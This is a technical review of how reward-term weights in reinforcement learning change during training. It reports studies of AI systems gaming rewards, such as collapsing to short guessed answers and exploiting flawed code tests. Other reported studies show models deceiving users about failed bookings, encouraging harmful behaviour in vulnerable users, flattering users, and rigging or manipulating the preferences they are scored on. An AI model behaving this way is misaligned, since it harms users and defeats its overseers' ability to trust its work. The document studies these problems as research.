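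Accurate measurements take many episodes because the main reward is all or nothing. If the agents deliver a 200-point salad in half of their episodes, the returns have a standard deviation of about 100. The table shows how often the β step would then raise the weight of a harmful term. The episode counts are for each of the two policies compared.

| True effect of the term | 200 episodes (standard error 10) | 800 episodes (standard error 5) | 3,200 episodes (standard error 2.5) |
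|---|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 16% | 2% | Almost never |
| −5 points | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| −1 point | 46% | 42% | 34% |

A feedback round in M3HF has about 5,000 training episodes, so 200 test episodes would add little computation, but 3,200 would add a lot. The hyperparameter table doesn't give the number of test episodes. Running more of them also wouldn't remove the randomness of training, since two teams trained on the same reward can end up with different policies. In the full M3HF runs, average return had a standard deviation of 10.8 across three seeds.

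One remedy would be to adjust the weight only when the measured change is at least twice its standard error. A term with no effect would then gain weight about 2% of the time instead of half the time. Many useful terms would also fail to gain weight, but they would keep their starting weight.

The β step comes after renormalisation, so the weights no longer add up to one. Suppose the original reward has a weight of 0.64, the first comment has a weight of 0.36, and β is 0.1. A successful test raises the comment's weight to 0.46, or 42% of the new total of 1.10. A failed test lowers it to 0.26, or 29% of the new total of 0.90. The comment's share rises by about 6 percentage points after a success and falls by about 7 after a failure.

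The total reward also becomes about 10% larger or smaller, which slightly changes its size relative to the entropy bonus. The next renormalisation restores the total but keeps the change in the terms' relative weights. Lemma B.1 assumes weights that add up to one, so it doesn't apply to the reward the agents train on after a β step. Renormalising again after the β step would fix this.

### Evidence on how fast the weights should move

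The clearest evidence that the speed of weight changes matters comes from Keddouri and colleagues' landmark task, where smoothing the changes turned a harmful extra reward into a helpful one. Their algorithm reused old experience, so the result may not apply to methods that learn only from fresh outputs.

Qian and colleagues wait five steps between weight updates so that the policy can learn from the current weights first. They also smooth each update, but they didn't test different intervals or amounts of smoothing.

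Their smoothing probably contributes little to stability. For a term below its target, and away from the limits on the weights, the two steps of the update combine into

new weight = old weight × (1 + 0.35 × gap)

Without the smoothing, the 0.35 would be 0.5, so smoothing makes each step 30% smaller. But the gap still comes from a single batch, so noise in that batch directly affects the weight. A running average of the scores, like Kim and colleagues', would reduce this noise. Qian and colleagues' weights move slowly mainly because the gaps are small. A gap of 0.05 raises a weight by less than 2% every five steps.

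M3HF changes its weights rarely but by large amounts. Its agents have roughly 10,000 gradient updates between reviews to adapt, but in the worked example the first comment immediately receives 36% of the total weight. Phasing in a new term over the first few dozen iterations would avoid this jump and leave most of the round for training at the term's full weight.

Lu and colleagues report that overly aggressive updates can hinder convergence. In their REINFORCE runs, the multiplier for extending the Pareto front was highest with equal weights, the only setting in which it lowered accuracy. This is weak evidence about the effect of update speed, because the three settings also had different weights and the changes in accuracy were small. The multiplier doesn't change the ratio of the weights, so at most the result shows a risk of moving the policy too fast. They also tried a multiplier that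 reacted three times as strongly to a gain, but chose the gentler version because it was the most stable of those they tried.

They found that their gradient method trained better when they effectively turned off clipping. This fits the two-timescale argument, since the policy can change faster without clipping and so keep up with the weights more easily. But clipping also breaks an assumption behind their weight rule, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the policy's speed.

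A direct test would train the same model with the same weight rule at several update intervals, using several seeds for each. It would need to make each weight change larger at longer intervals, because weights that change a fifth as often would otherwise move only about a fifth as far. Comparing a small change every 5 steps with one five times as large every 25 steps would show whether the policy benefits from the extra time between changes.

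## Whether changing weights prevents or invites reward hacking

Weights that change slowly enough for stable learning can still reward the wrong behaviour. Changing them might reduce reward hacking, because an exploit learned under one set of weights may earn little reward under the next. It might also make hacking worse, because the rule that sets the weights usually depends on the policy's own scores, so an exploit that raises one reward term's score could also raise that term's weight.

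Whether changing the weights prevents reward hacking depends on why they change. Suppose the kitchen's delivery weight is 0.9 on a random half of shifts and 0.5 on the rest, and the agents can't tell which. Policy A scores 9.2 on the first kind of shift and 6 on the second. Its average, 7.6, equals its score at a fixed weight of 0.7. This holds for every policy because a weighted sum is linear, so random changes favour the same policy as their average does. GRPO's division makes this only approximately true, but unpredictability alone should still offer little protection. The change has to respond to the exploit, as DR Tulu's new criterion did when answers began to contain irrelevant code.

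Standard training gives a policy little incentive to manipulate its own reward weights. GRPO compares outputs under the same weights, so an output receives no reward for its effect on the weights used in the next update. An accidental feedback loop is more likely. If the policy exploits one reward term, that term's score rises, its weight increases, and the exploit spreads faster. However, if the weights change within an episode, an agent could earn more reward by influencing the change.

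### An easy reward beside a hard one

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest analysis of how one reward term can crowd out another. Its model has a policy that chooses among three actions, a main reward, such as one for a correct answer, and an auxiliary reward, such as one for a short answer. Each reward is either 0 or 1.

- The null action earns neither reward.
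- The shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the main one with probability η.
- The careful action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns only the main reward with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

So η describes how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ how often a careful attempt succeeds when it can't earn both. Let f(main, auxiliary) be the combined reward, and suppose it treats the two terms interchangeably, as an equally weighted sum does. The shortcut's expected reward then exceeds the careful action's by

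(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a simple sum, the shortcut earns 1.10 on average and the careful action earns 1.01, a difference of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The shortcut earns more whenever η and ρ are both below 1, because it always receives its own reward and the careful action sometimes doesn't.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then drives the probability of the shortcut towards 1 from any starting policy. The proof uses the average update and ignores sampling noise. In their example, the policy starts with a 45% chance of the careful action and a 5% chance of the shortcut. The careful action becomes more likely at first, because it is much better than doing nothing, but the shortcut later replaces it. If people put 90% of the weight on the main reward, the careful action is worth 0.83 to them and the shortcut only 0.19.

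Equal weights make a short wrong answer worth as much as a long correct one, so the shortcut is the best policy for the reward the developer wrote. It counts as hacking only if people care enough about the main reward, which in this model means that their weight on it, multiplied by ρ, exceeds their weight on the auxiliary reward. The obvious remedy would be to lower the auxiliary weight.

### Why a lower weight may not be enough

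That remedy works in the model with a simple policy gradient, which favors the careful action if the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the main weight is below ρ.

The range of safe auxiliary weights is narrower under GRPO because it divides by each group's standard deviation. If no answer in a group of eight is correct and two are short, the short ones get an advantage of 1.73 whether the auxiliary weight is 0.5 or 0.001, because the weight cancels out. Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. The same kind of cancellation caused Wang's household agents to collapse. Li and colleagues calculated that, for incompatible rewards and groups of eight, the largest safe auxiliary weight at ρ = 0.5 was 52% or 29% of the main weight, depending on the starting policy. At ρ = 0.2, even 0.1% of the main weight was too much.

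They then trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard maths problems. One auxiliary reward was for answers under 200 tokens. The other was for negative final answers. This second reward was deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows pass@4, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward used in training | Brevity, 1.7B | Negative, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative, 4B |
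|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Each term normalised (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Auxiliary reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and the brevity reward, both models ended up giving nine-token answers that were mostly guesses. With the negative-answer reward, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led the smaller model to give almost 100% negative answers, and lower weights only delayed this. But a weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse in the 4-billion-parameter model, so a low fixed weight sometimes works, though it is hard to know in advance when it will.

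The set-up probably made the main reward harder to earn than usual. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, and the untrained models averaged 479 and 497, so many answers must have been cut off. Under the same limit, a 30-billion-parameter model had 92% of its answers cut off and solved 5% of problems, compared with 68% with a limit of 8,192.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, that larger model did much better under the brevity reward. Its final accuracy was 0.579 with equal weights, compared with 0.708 when trained for correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, it kept pace with the correctness-only run for most of training, but its accuracy then collapsed to 0.044.

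### Two tests of weights that moved

Li and colleagues also tested weights that change during training. In the Lagrange multiplier runs, the rule required at least half of the answers to earn the auxiliary reward. The multiplier started at 0.5, with a step size of 0.05. When nearly every answer earned the auxiliary reward, the multiplier fell by about 0.025 per batch and reached zero in about 20 batches, after which only correctness counted. Both Qwen models still ended in collapse on both tasks.

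This probably happened because the weight fell too late. A model that always answers in nine tokens no longer produces the longer reasoning that a correctness reward could reinforce. The same rule worked better for two Llama models with the brevity reward, keeping accuracy above 0.6, compared with 0.766 for the correctness reward alone. The negative-answer runs are a less fair test of changing weights, because the rule required half of all answers to be negative when hardly any should have been.

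The other method, Rubric Dropout, ignores the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups. With the brevity reward, the smaller model kept 54% of the accuracy it had when trained on correctness alone, and the larger model kept 40%. With the negative-answer reward, the smaller model kept 9% and the larger model kept 97%. The 97% result was the only success, and it came in the same setting where fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1 had worked. This fits the argument that random changes act much like a lower fixed weight.

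### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

The method that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the main one. With one auxiliary term, the combined reward is

main × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. GDPO used a similar condition, giving its length reward only to correct answers. In the three-action model, the careful action now wins from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as it sometimes succeeds and the two rewards are not perfectly compatible.

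With the conditional reward, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for equal weights. Its answers averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than with correctness alone, but its pass@4 was about 5 points lower. The method also worked for writing programs. When the auxiliary reward was for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, equal weights reduced the smaller model's pass@4 to zero. The conditional reward kept it at 0.335, about the same as correctness alone.

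The most useful result for changing weights during training may be that λ had little effect on accuracy. Across runs with λ from 0.25 to 4, the smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt stayed between 0.254 and 0.282, compared with 0.310 with correctness alone and 0.119 with equal weights. A developer could probably adjust λ to follow people's wishes without much risk of collapse, although each of these runs kept it fixed.

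However, the control would be coarse. The share of short answers varied between 43% and 62% and didn't rise steadily with λ. At λ = 1, 39% of all answers were both short and wrong. The condition removes the reward for such answers but doesn't penalize them.

The method also requires identifying the main reward. Li and colleagues train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and choose the reward that moves the model least, per token, from its original behaviour. On the Qwen models, the auxiliary rewards moved it 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so this test identified the main reward every time. But the test measures how unusual the learned behaviour is for the original model, which needn't match what people value. A kitchen owner who decides that tidiness now matters as much as delivery has no single main reward to protect. Li and colleagues leave that case to future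 work.

### Giving every term the same spread

Some reward hacking comes from a mismatch of scale. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that a term's correlation with GRPO's advantage grows with the term's spread. For uncorrelated terms in a very large group, it is

standard deviation of the term / standard deviation of the total reward

If two reward terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second. Like GDPO, MO-GRPO standardises each term within the group, which makes both correlations 0.71.

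Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, the readability score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, chose the trained model's translations over the original model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, the figure was 68.8%, and both training scores rose slightly.

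MO-GRPO changes the weight of each reward term from group to group, because it divides the term by its standard deviation within the group. This can reinforce a shortcut. For example, if four of eight answers are correct but long, one is short but wrong, and three are neither correct nor short, GRPO with equal weights gives each correct answer and the short one the same advantage, 0.77. MO-GRPO gives each correct answer 0.62 and the short one 1.65, because short answers are rarer than correct ones in this group and the length term therefore has a smaller standard deviation.

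In the maths experiments, MO-GRPO collapsed on both Qwen models and both tasks, as the table shows. The theorem from Li and colleagues doesn't cover MO-GRPO. In their calculations, it reached the shortcut sooner than GRPO when the rewards were compatible 10% of the time, but it kept the careful action from the same starting policy when they were compatible 20% of the time.

The translation and maths results are compatible because the hacking had different causes. In translation, readability dominated because its scores varied more, which normalisation corrects. In maths, correctness and brevity were both scored 0 or 1, and brevity dominated because it was easier to achieve. Dropping GRPO's division didn't help in maths either, though it had worked for Wang's household agents.

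Li and colleagues did not test GDPO. With equal weights, GDPO normalises rewards the same way as MO-GRPO, so it probably has the same weakness when one reward is much easier than another.

### How rules that follow progress might treat a shortcut

None of these experiments used a rule that favours improving terms or one that favours lagging terms. The untested calculation below applies the two simple rules from the earlier kitchen example to invented scores that follow the pattern of the brevity experiments. The improvement rule starts from equal weights in each row.

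| Stage | Correctness | Brevity | Brevity weight, improvement rule | Brevity weight, lagging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut begins to spread | 0.30 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Shortcut takes over | 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| After the collapse | 0.10 to 0.10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The feedback loop arises because the rule gives more weight to terms that are improving. Brevity improves fastest when the policy is learning to exploit it, and falling correctness reduces the weight on correctness further. Once brevity stops improving, the rule stops giving it extra weight, but by then the policy has collapsed. A rule could avoid part of this problem by counting a term's improvement only if the main score didn't fall.

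The rule that favours lagging terms moves the weights in the right direction, but perhaps too little and too late. With two terms, it can't lower the brevity weight below 0.27. It also can't distinguish a shortcut that the policy has hardly discovered from a skill that it hasn't learned. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model gave correct answers 4.9% of the time and short ones 1.1% of the time, so the rule would start by giving brevity slightly more weight.

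Real weighting rules can behave better than the simplified ones. Lu and colleagues' gradient method lowered the weight on brevity, and accuracy held up. Their model already solved more than 80% of its problems, so most groups of sampled answers probably included correct ones to learn from. Kim and colleagues' chess system protects its main reward by excluding it from the rewards whose weights change.

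### Exploits that return with the old reward

Correcting a reward can stop reward hacking while leaving the policy able to resume it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with a flawed set of program tests. A program could pass these tests by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, ending the test run early, or changing the test configuration. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on a complete set.

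At about step 180, 40% of the model's programs were hacks. The researchers copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards. In the copy trained on the complete tests, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%.

They also checked whether the model still recognised the exploits. They showed it a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models scored the replies. The model showed a clear grasp of all three points for about 73% of the programs both before and after the switch.

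After 80 steps on the complete tests, the researchers brought back the flawed ones. The copy's hack rate reached 25% in 22 steps, whereas the original model had needed 164. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the remembered exploit, since the copy started with a hack rate of 3% and had already practiced coding much more. A better control would be a model trained for equally long on only the complete tests before being trained on the flawed ones.

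Other copies of the model trained on tests that blocked two of the three exploits. Hacking shifted to the third, which made up 85% to 91% of all hacks 60 steps later. The model's replies began to show an understanding of that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it became common in the model's programs. The changing reward kept this policy from optimizing a fixed target, but the policy adapted quickly.

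The experiment by Beigi and colleagues suggests a risk for rules that favour lagging terms, although it replaced the whole reward and so doesn't show what a partial change of weight would do. Suppose a rule lowers the weight of an exploited speed term, the policy stops exploiting it, and its speed score falls. The rule would then raise the weight again because speed was lagging, and the policy might relearn the exploit much faster than it first learned it. Fixing the term before restoring its weight would be safer.

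### Weights chosen before the exploit exists

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether good performance during tuning shows that the weights are safe. It used simulated agents that found keys and opened doors in small grid worlds. Besides the task reward, each agent had four artificial needs, which it could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. Relieving a need earned a reward that depended on that need's weight.

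Two search methods tried 240 settings of the weights and other parameters in 1,440 training runs, and another 120 runs compared the finalists. On a task not used in the search, agents with the selected reward learned better than agents with only the task reward or a bonus for novelty.

Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with a new action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. This action gave agents the full value of the needs at once. The agents' success rate, averaged over training, was 0.829 without the action and 0.136 with it, which was lower than the rate for agents with no artificial needs.

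Even with the exploit, an agent could earn at most about 0.64 in total reward per episode from the needs under this set of weights. Normally, it had to explore and handle objects to earn that amount, which also helped it solve the task. The reset action let it collect the reward without doing this useful work.

The search had judged weights by task success, much as M3HF's task-score check does, and it couldn't penalise an exploit that was absent during the search. Metoyer kept the selected weights fixed during the test. A rule that still tracked task success might have detected the collapse and lowered the weights on the needs, but the Lagrange multiplier runs show that such a correction can come too late.

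### Training against the worst plausible weights

A more cautious approach is to assume that the weights are wrong and prepare for the most harmful errors. Suppose the kitchen's designer knows only that the owner's delivery weight is between 0.5 and 0.8. Policy A's lowest score is 6, at a weight of 0.5, and Policy B's is 6.6, at 0.8. Policy D never scores below 7.5, so it is the safest choice. The worst-case weights depend on the policy, because they always put as much weight as the range allows on whatever the policy does badly.

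Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, develop this idea for training. They start with a reference policy whose behaviour is acceptable, and assume that the written reward and the true one have a correlation of r on the situations that this policy encounters. Elsewhere, the two may differ widely. After rescaling the written reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, they train for the worst true reward that fits this assumption. This is equivalent to maximising

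r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

where P is the policy's average written reward and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. At r = 0.9, the two multipliers are 0.90 and 0.44. At r = 0.4, they are 0.40 and 0.92, so a less trustworthy reward makes the policy stay closer to familiar behaviour.

If the assumption holds and the policy avoids situations that the reference policy never encounters, the true return improves by at least this amount, up to a fixed scale. A second version, closer to changing weights, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms with non-negative weights. It repeatedly finds the worst weights for the current policy and trains the policy on them.

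The researchers tested the approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering game and chatbot training, with five random seeds each. Both versions had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that only penalises departures from the reference policy, as expected, since they optimise worst-case return. On the true reward, they were competitive with the earlier method. A developer would have to choose r without seeing the true reward. The researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return.

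The version with adjustable weights lost some of its advantage when the true reward contained terms it hadn't trained on. In the pandemic task, for example, the written reward covered infections and the strictness of restrictions, but the true reward also included political costs. The more general version held up better because it limits unfamiliar behaviour without needing a list of possible problems.

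## Which changes in preference the weights should follow

Suppose users ask for a tidier kitchen. A new reward term raises tidiness from 3 to 7, but deliveries fall from 20 to 18 a shift. A rule that scores new terms by deliveries, as M3HF's β step does, will then lower the tidiness weight.

If the users still want deliveries above all, the rule has protected them from bad feedback. A reviewer may comment on a short recording without knowing how the advice would affect deliveries, whereas the delivery count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But if the users' aim has changed, the rule stops the weights from following it, however often they ask.

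The delivery count falls in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which reading is right. With a delivery weight of w, the change is worth making when 4(1 − w) > 2w, or when w is below two thirds. If a user's delivery weight has fallen from 0.7 to 0.6, the change now gains her 0.4, whereas before it would have lost her 0.2. The rule would need her current weights to account for this, but those are what it is supposed to find.

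*IncentRL* (2026) gives an exact example of the same conflict in a single decision. One action earns a task reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of log 4 for departing from the stated preference. The other earns no task reward but fits the preference perfectly. Once the weight on the preference exceeds 1/log 4, or about 0.72, the second action is the better choice. A strong preference may therefore require a lower task score.

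A developer could get the most direct evidence by showing users tidy and messy shifts, with the delivery counts for each, and asking which they prefer. If they choose the tidy shifts, and do so again a few weeks later, either their aim has changed or the original weights never matched it. The tidiness weight should rise in both cases. If they go back to the messy shifts once they see the counts, the rule was right. Training for longer before asking would also make sense, since the agents may learn to be tidy without losing deliveries.

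Even when an answer is stable, the agents may have caused the change in preference. An owner who has watched months of fast, messy shifts might stop minding the mess.

### A system that can change the preference it is scored on

Carroll and colleagues model this possibility with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, and one rule gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together:

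T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

The system's actions can therefore change the person's reward function as well as the world. A developer could treat θ as part of the state, but would still have to decide which θ to use when scoring each step.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him believe them, and doing nothing returns him to his natural view. His reward for each action depends on his view at the time.

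| Bob's view | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over ten steps, the totals are 100 and 800. A system that maximises Bob's ratings will therefore convert him, although he objects at the start.

An agent in the kitchen could gain in the same way. With policies A, D and B available, the best weighted total is 7.5 for an owner who weights delivery and tidiness equally, 9.2 at a delivery weight of 0.9, and 10 if she cares only about deliveries. An agent that could shift her weights without a penalty would score highest by making her preferences extreme. This holds for any set of policies. Each policy's total plots as a straight line against the delivery weight, and the best total at each weight is the highest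 of these lines, so no weight between the two extremes can give a higher best total than both of them.

Shortening the period over which the system adds up reward helps in Bob's case, since converting him doesn't increase total reward over one or two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for models with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the change raises the average reward that the system can reach, it always increases total reward over a long enough period.

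But a short horizon can create other problems. For example, clickbait gets clicks right away but reduces users' trust later, so a system is penalized for recommending it only if the horizon is long enough to include that loss. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in the preferences they use to score the system's actions.

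| Objective | Preferences that count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | It pays to change them, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections don't count, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Early views get locked in, and the system may still change the person |
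| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided that they develop as they would have without the system | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
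| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still influence people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | Often only inaction is allowed |

Initial reward can make a system keep serving a person's original preferences after they have changed. This problem is easy to miss because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant motivates him to become one, and he then hates it. If the assistant is scored by his initial ambition, it should keep encouraging him forever.

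M3HF's task-score check resembles initial reward, because it uses the original reward to evaluate every later comment. A reward fitted to recent comparisons is closer to real-time reward, especially if a developer keeps refitting it while people use the system. Refitting doesn't prevent lock-in either, because if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the developer asks him again, he will say he wants more of them.

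Carroll and colleagues also argue that no general formula can determine which preferences to follow. They describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. Her rewards are the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would side with Diana after she is energised but with Bob before he is converted, yet any formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Information about how each change came about could distinguish them, but a rule that adjusts weights from scores and comparisons doesn't have it.

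### When an agent can steer what it learns

Carroll and colleagues assume that the person's reward functions are known. A system that has to learn the reward by asking may also gain by controlling the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever reward function the parent names. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, while becoming a doctor gives only 1 under the doctor's.

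The child can choose the answer if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whichever policy the agent follows:

sum over histories h of P(h | policy) × expected reward function after h

This must hold from every point in the process onwards. For example, if each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child can expect half of each reward whichever parent it asks.

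A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the agent's experience only provides evidence about those facts. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals what both think.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then tries to lose.

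With a riggable process, an agent may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it could learn. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

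They also trained simple agents in a small grid world, where the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking, stayed half uncertain and went for the money. It expected 4.9 points but got −0.1 by the correct reward. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but got 2.45, while an agent that followed only the mother got 5.0.

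A kitchen agent could rig its reward weights by choosing when to ask the owner about their preferences. If the owner wants speed at lunch and tidiness before an inspection, an agent that finds speed easier would ask at lunch. The developer could prevent this by setting the times for asking in advance.

As a more general remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward that people would have given if the agent had followed some default policy, or if nobody had switched it on. The agent can't change that reward, but somebody has to estimate it. The remedy also excludes useful lessons, such as what an owner learns from seeing the agents stack plates on the floor. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, Armstrong and colleagues expect it to be riggable almost always.

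These agents take the learning process into account when they plan, but most of the weight rules described earlier give a policy little reason to do so. The risk is greater when the user gives a rating after the output, because the policy can then get more reward by producing outputs that influence the user.

### Experiments on training from users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

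This is close to Bob's case, because the model's advice changed how users felt when they gave later ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up is unrealistic if it applies to everyone. They argue that a few vulnerable users would be enough for the problem to arise, and tested this with users who talked about problems such as drug use. Only 2% of these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

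The remedies helped only partly. Harmful behaviour in these conversations persisted even when up to 75% of the training data came from standard safety datasets. In a booking task, the model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When another language model filtered out bad conversations before training, the booking model stopped doing this but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

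*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model can't tell which users want flattery. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in RLVER, an environment where a language model plays the user and the user's emotional reaction is the reward. In the standard mix, 24.6% of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0% to 50%.

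They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of these posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised the rate by 3.1 percentage points when one judge model labeled the responses, and by 4.4 when another did.

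Asking for honesty barely reduced the increase. Across the six runs with a share of 24.6% or 50%, the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request.

The models became more likely to side with posters whether or not they were at fault, though they could still tell the two groups apart. Based on the first judge's labels, the fitted trends imply that at a share of 50% the model would side with about 79% of posters who were not at fault, up from 61%, and with about 50% of those who were.

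But when the model could see each user's goal during training, it sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and with other at-fault posters less often than before training. This matches the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

The share of validation-seeking users therefore acts like an implicit reward weight. If more of them join a service, a model trained on everyone's reactions will flatter more, even if no individual's preferences have changed. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional reward with a rating of the whole dialogue by another model, which was given the user's reactions but not the user's goal.

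Both studies used simulated users. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs fixed goals, so that study shows a model exploiting a preference rather than changing it. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people judging their answers.

Standard tests often missed the problem. After training, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen models scored about the same as before on existing measures of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Preference data may not reveal it either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that 11 models took whichever side the user was on in 48% of moral conflicts, and that preference datasets rewarded this kind of behaviour. Weights fitted to such data would favour flattery even without any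 drift.

### Deciding which changes to accept

One cautious option is to limit how far the weights can move. Qian and colleagues keep each weight within a permitted range, though they do so to stabilise training. In the kitchen, a range of 0.5 to 0.8 for the delivery weight would always allow policy D and would stop an agent from making the owner's preferences extreme. It would also block an owner who had good reasons to move to 0.4. Limiting the size of each step would only slow a harmful change, since steps of 0.05 go from 0.7 to 0.4 in six rounds, but the delay would give somebody time to notice.

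Another option is to rely on earlier or more considered preferences. Relying on earlier ones leads to the lock-in described above. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should follow what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues classify this as a privileged reward and doubt that anyone could measure it, because nobody is ever in that ideal state.

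A more practical version would separate passing wants from lasting commitments. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict. An owner who tells the agents to skip the wiping during a rush may still value a clean kitchen, so the system could change the weights only for that rush. But this doesn't settle cases like Alice's, in which someone overrides her own long-term plan.

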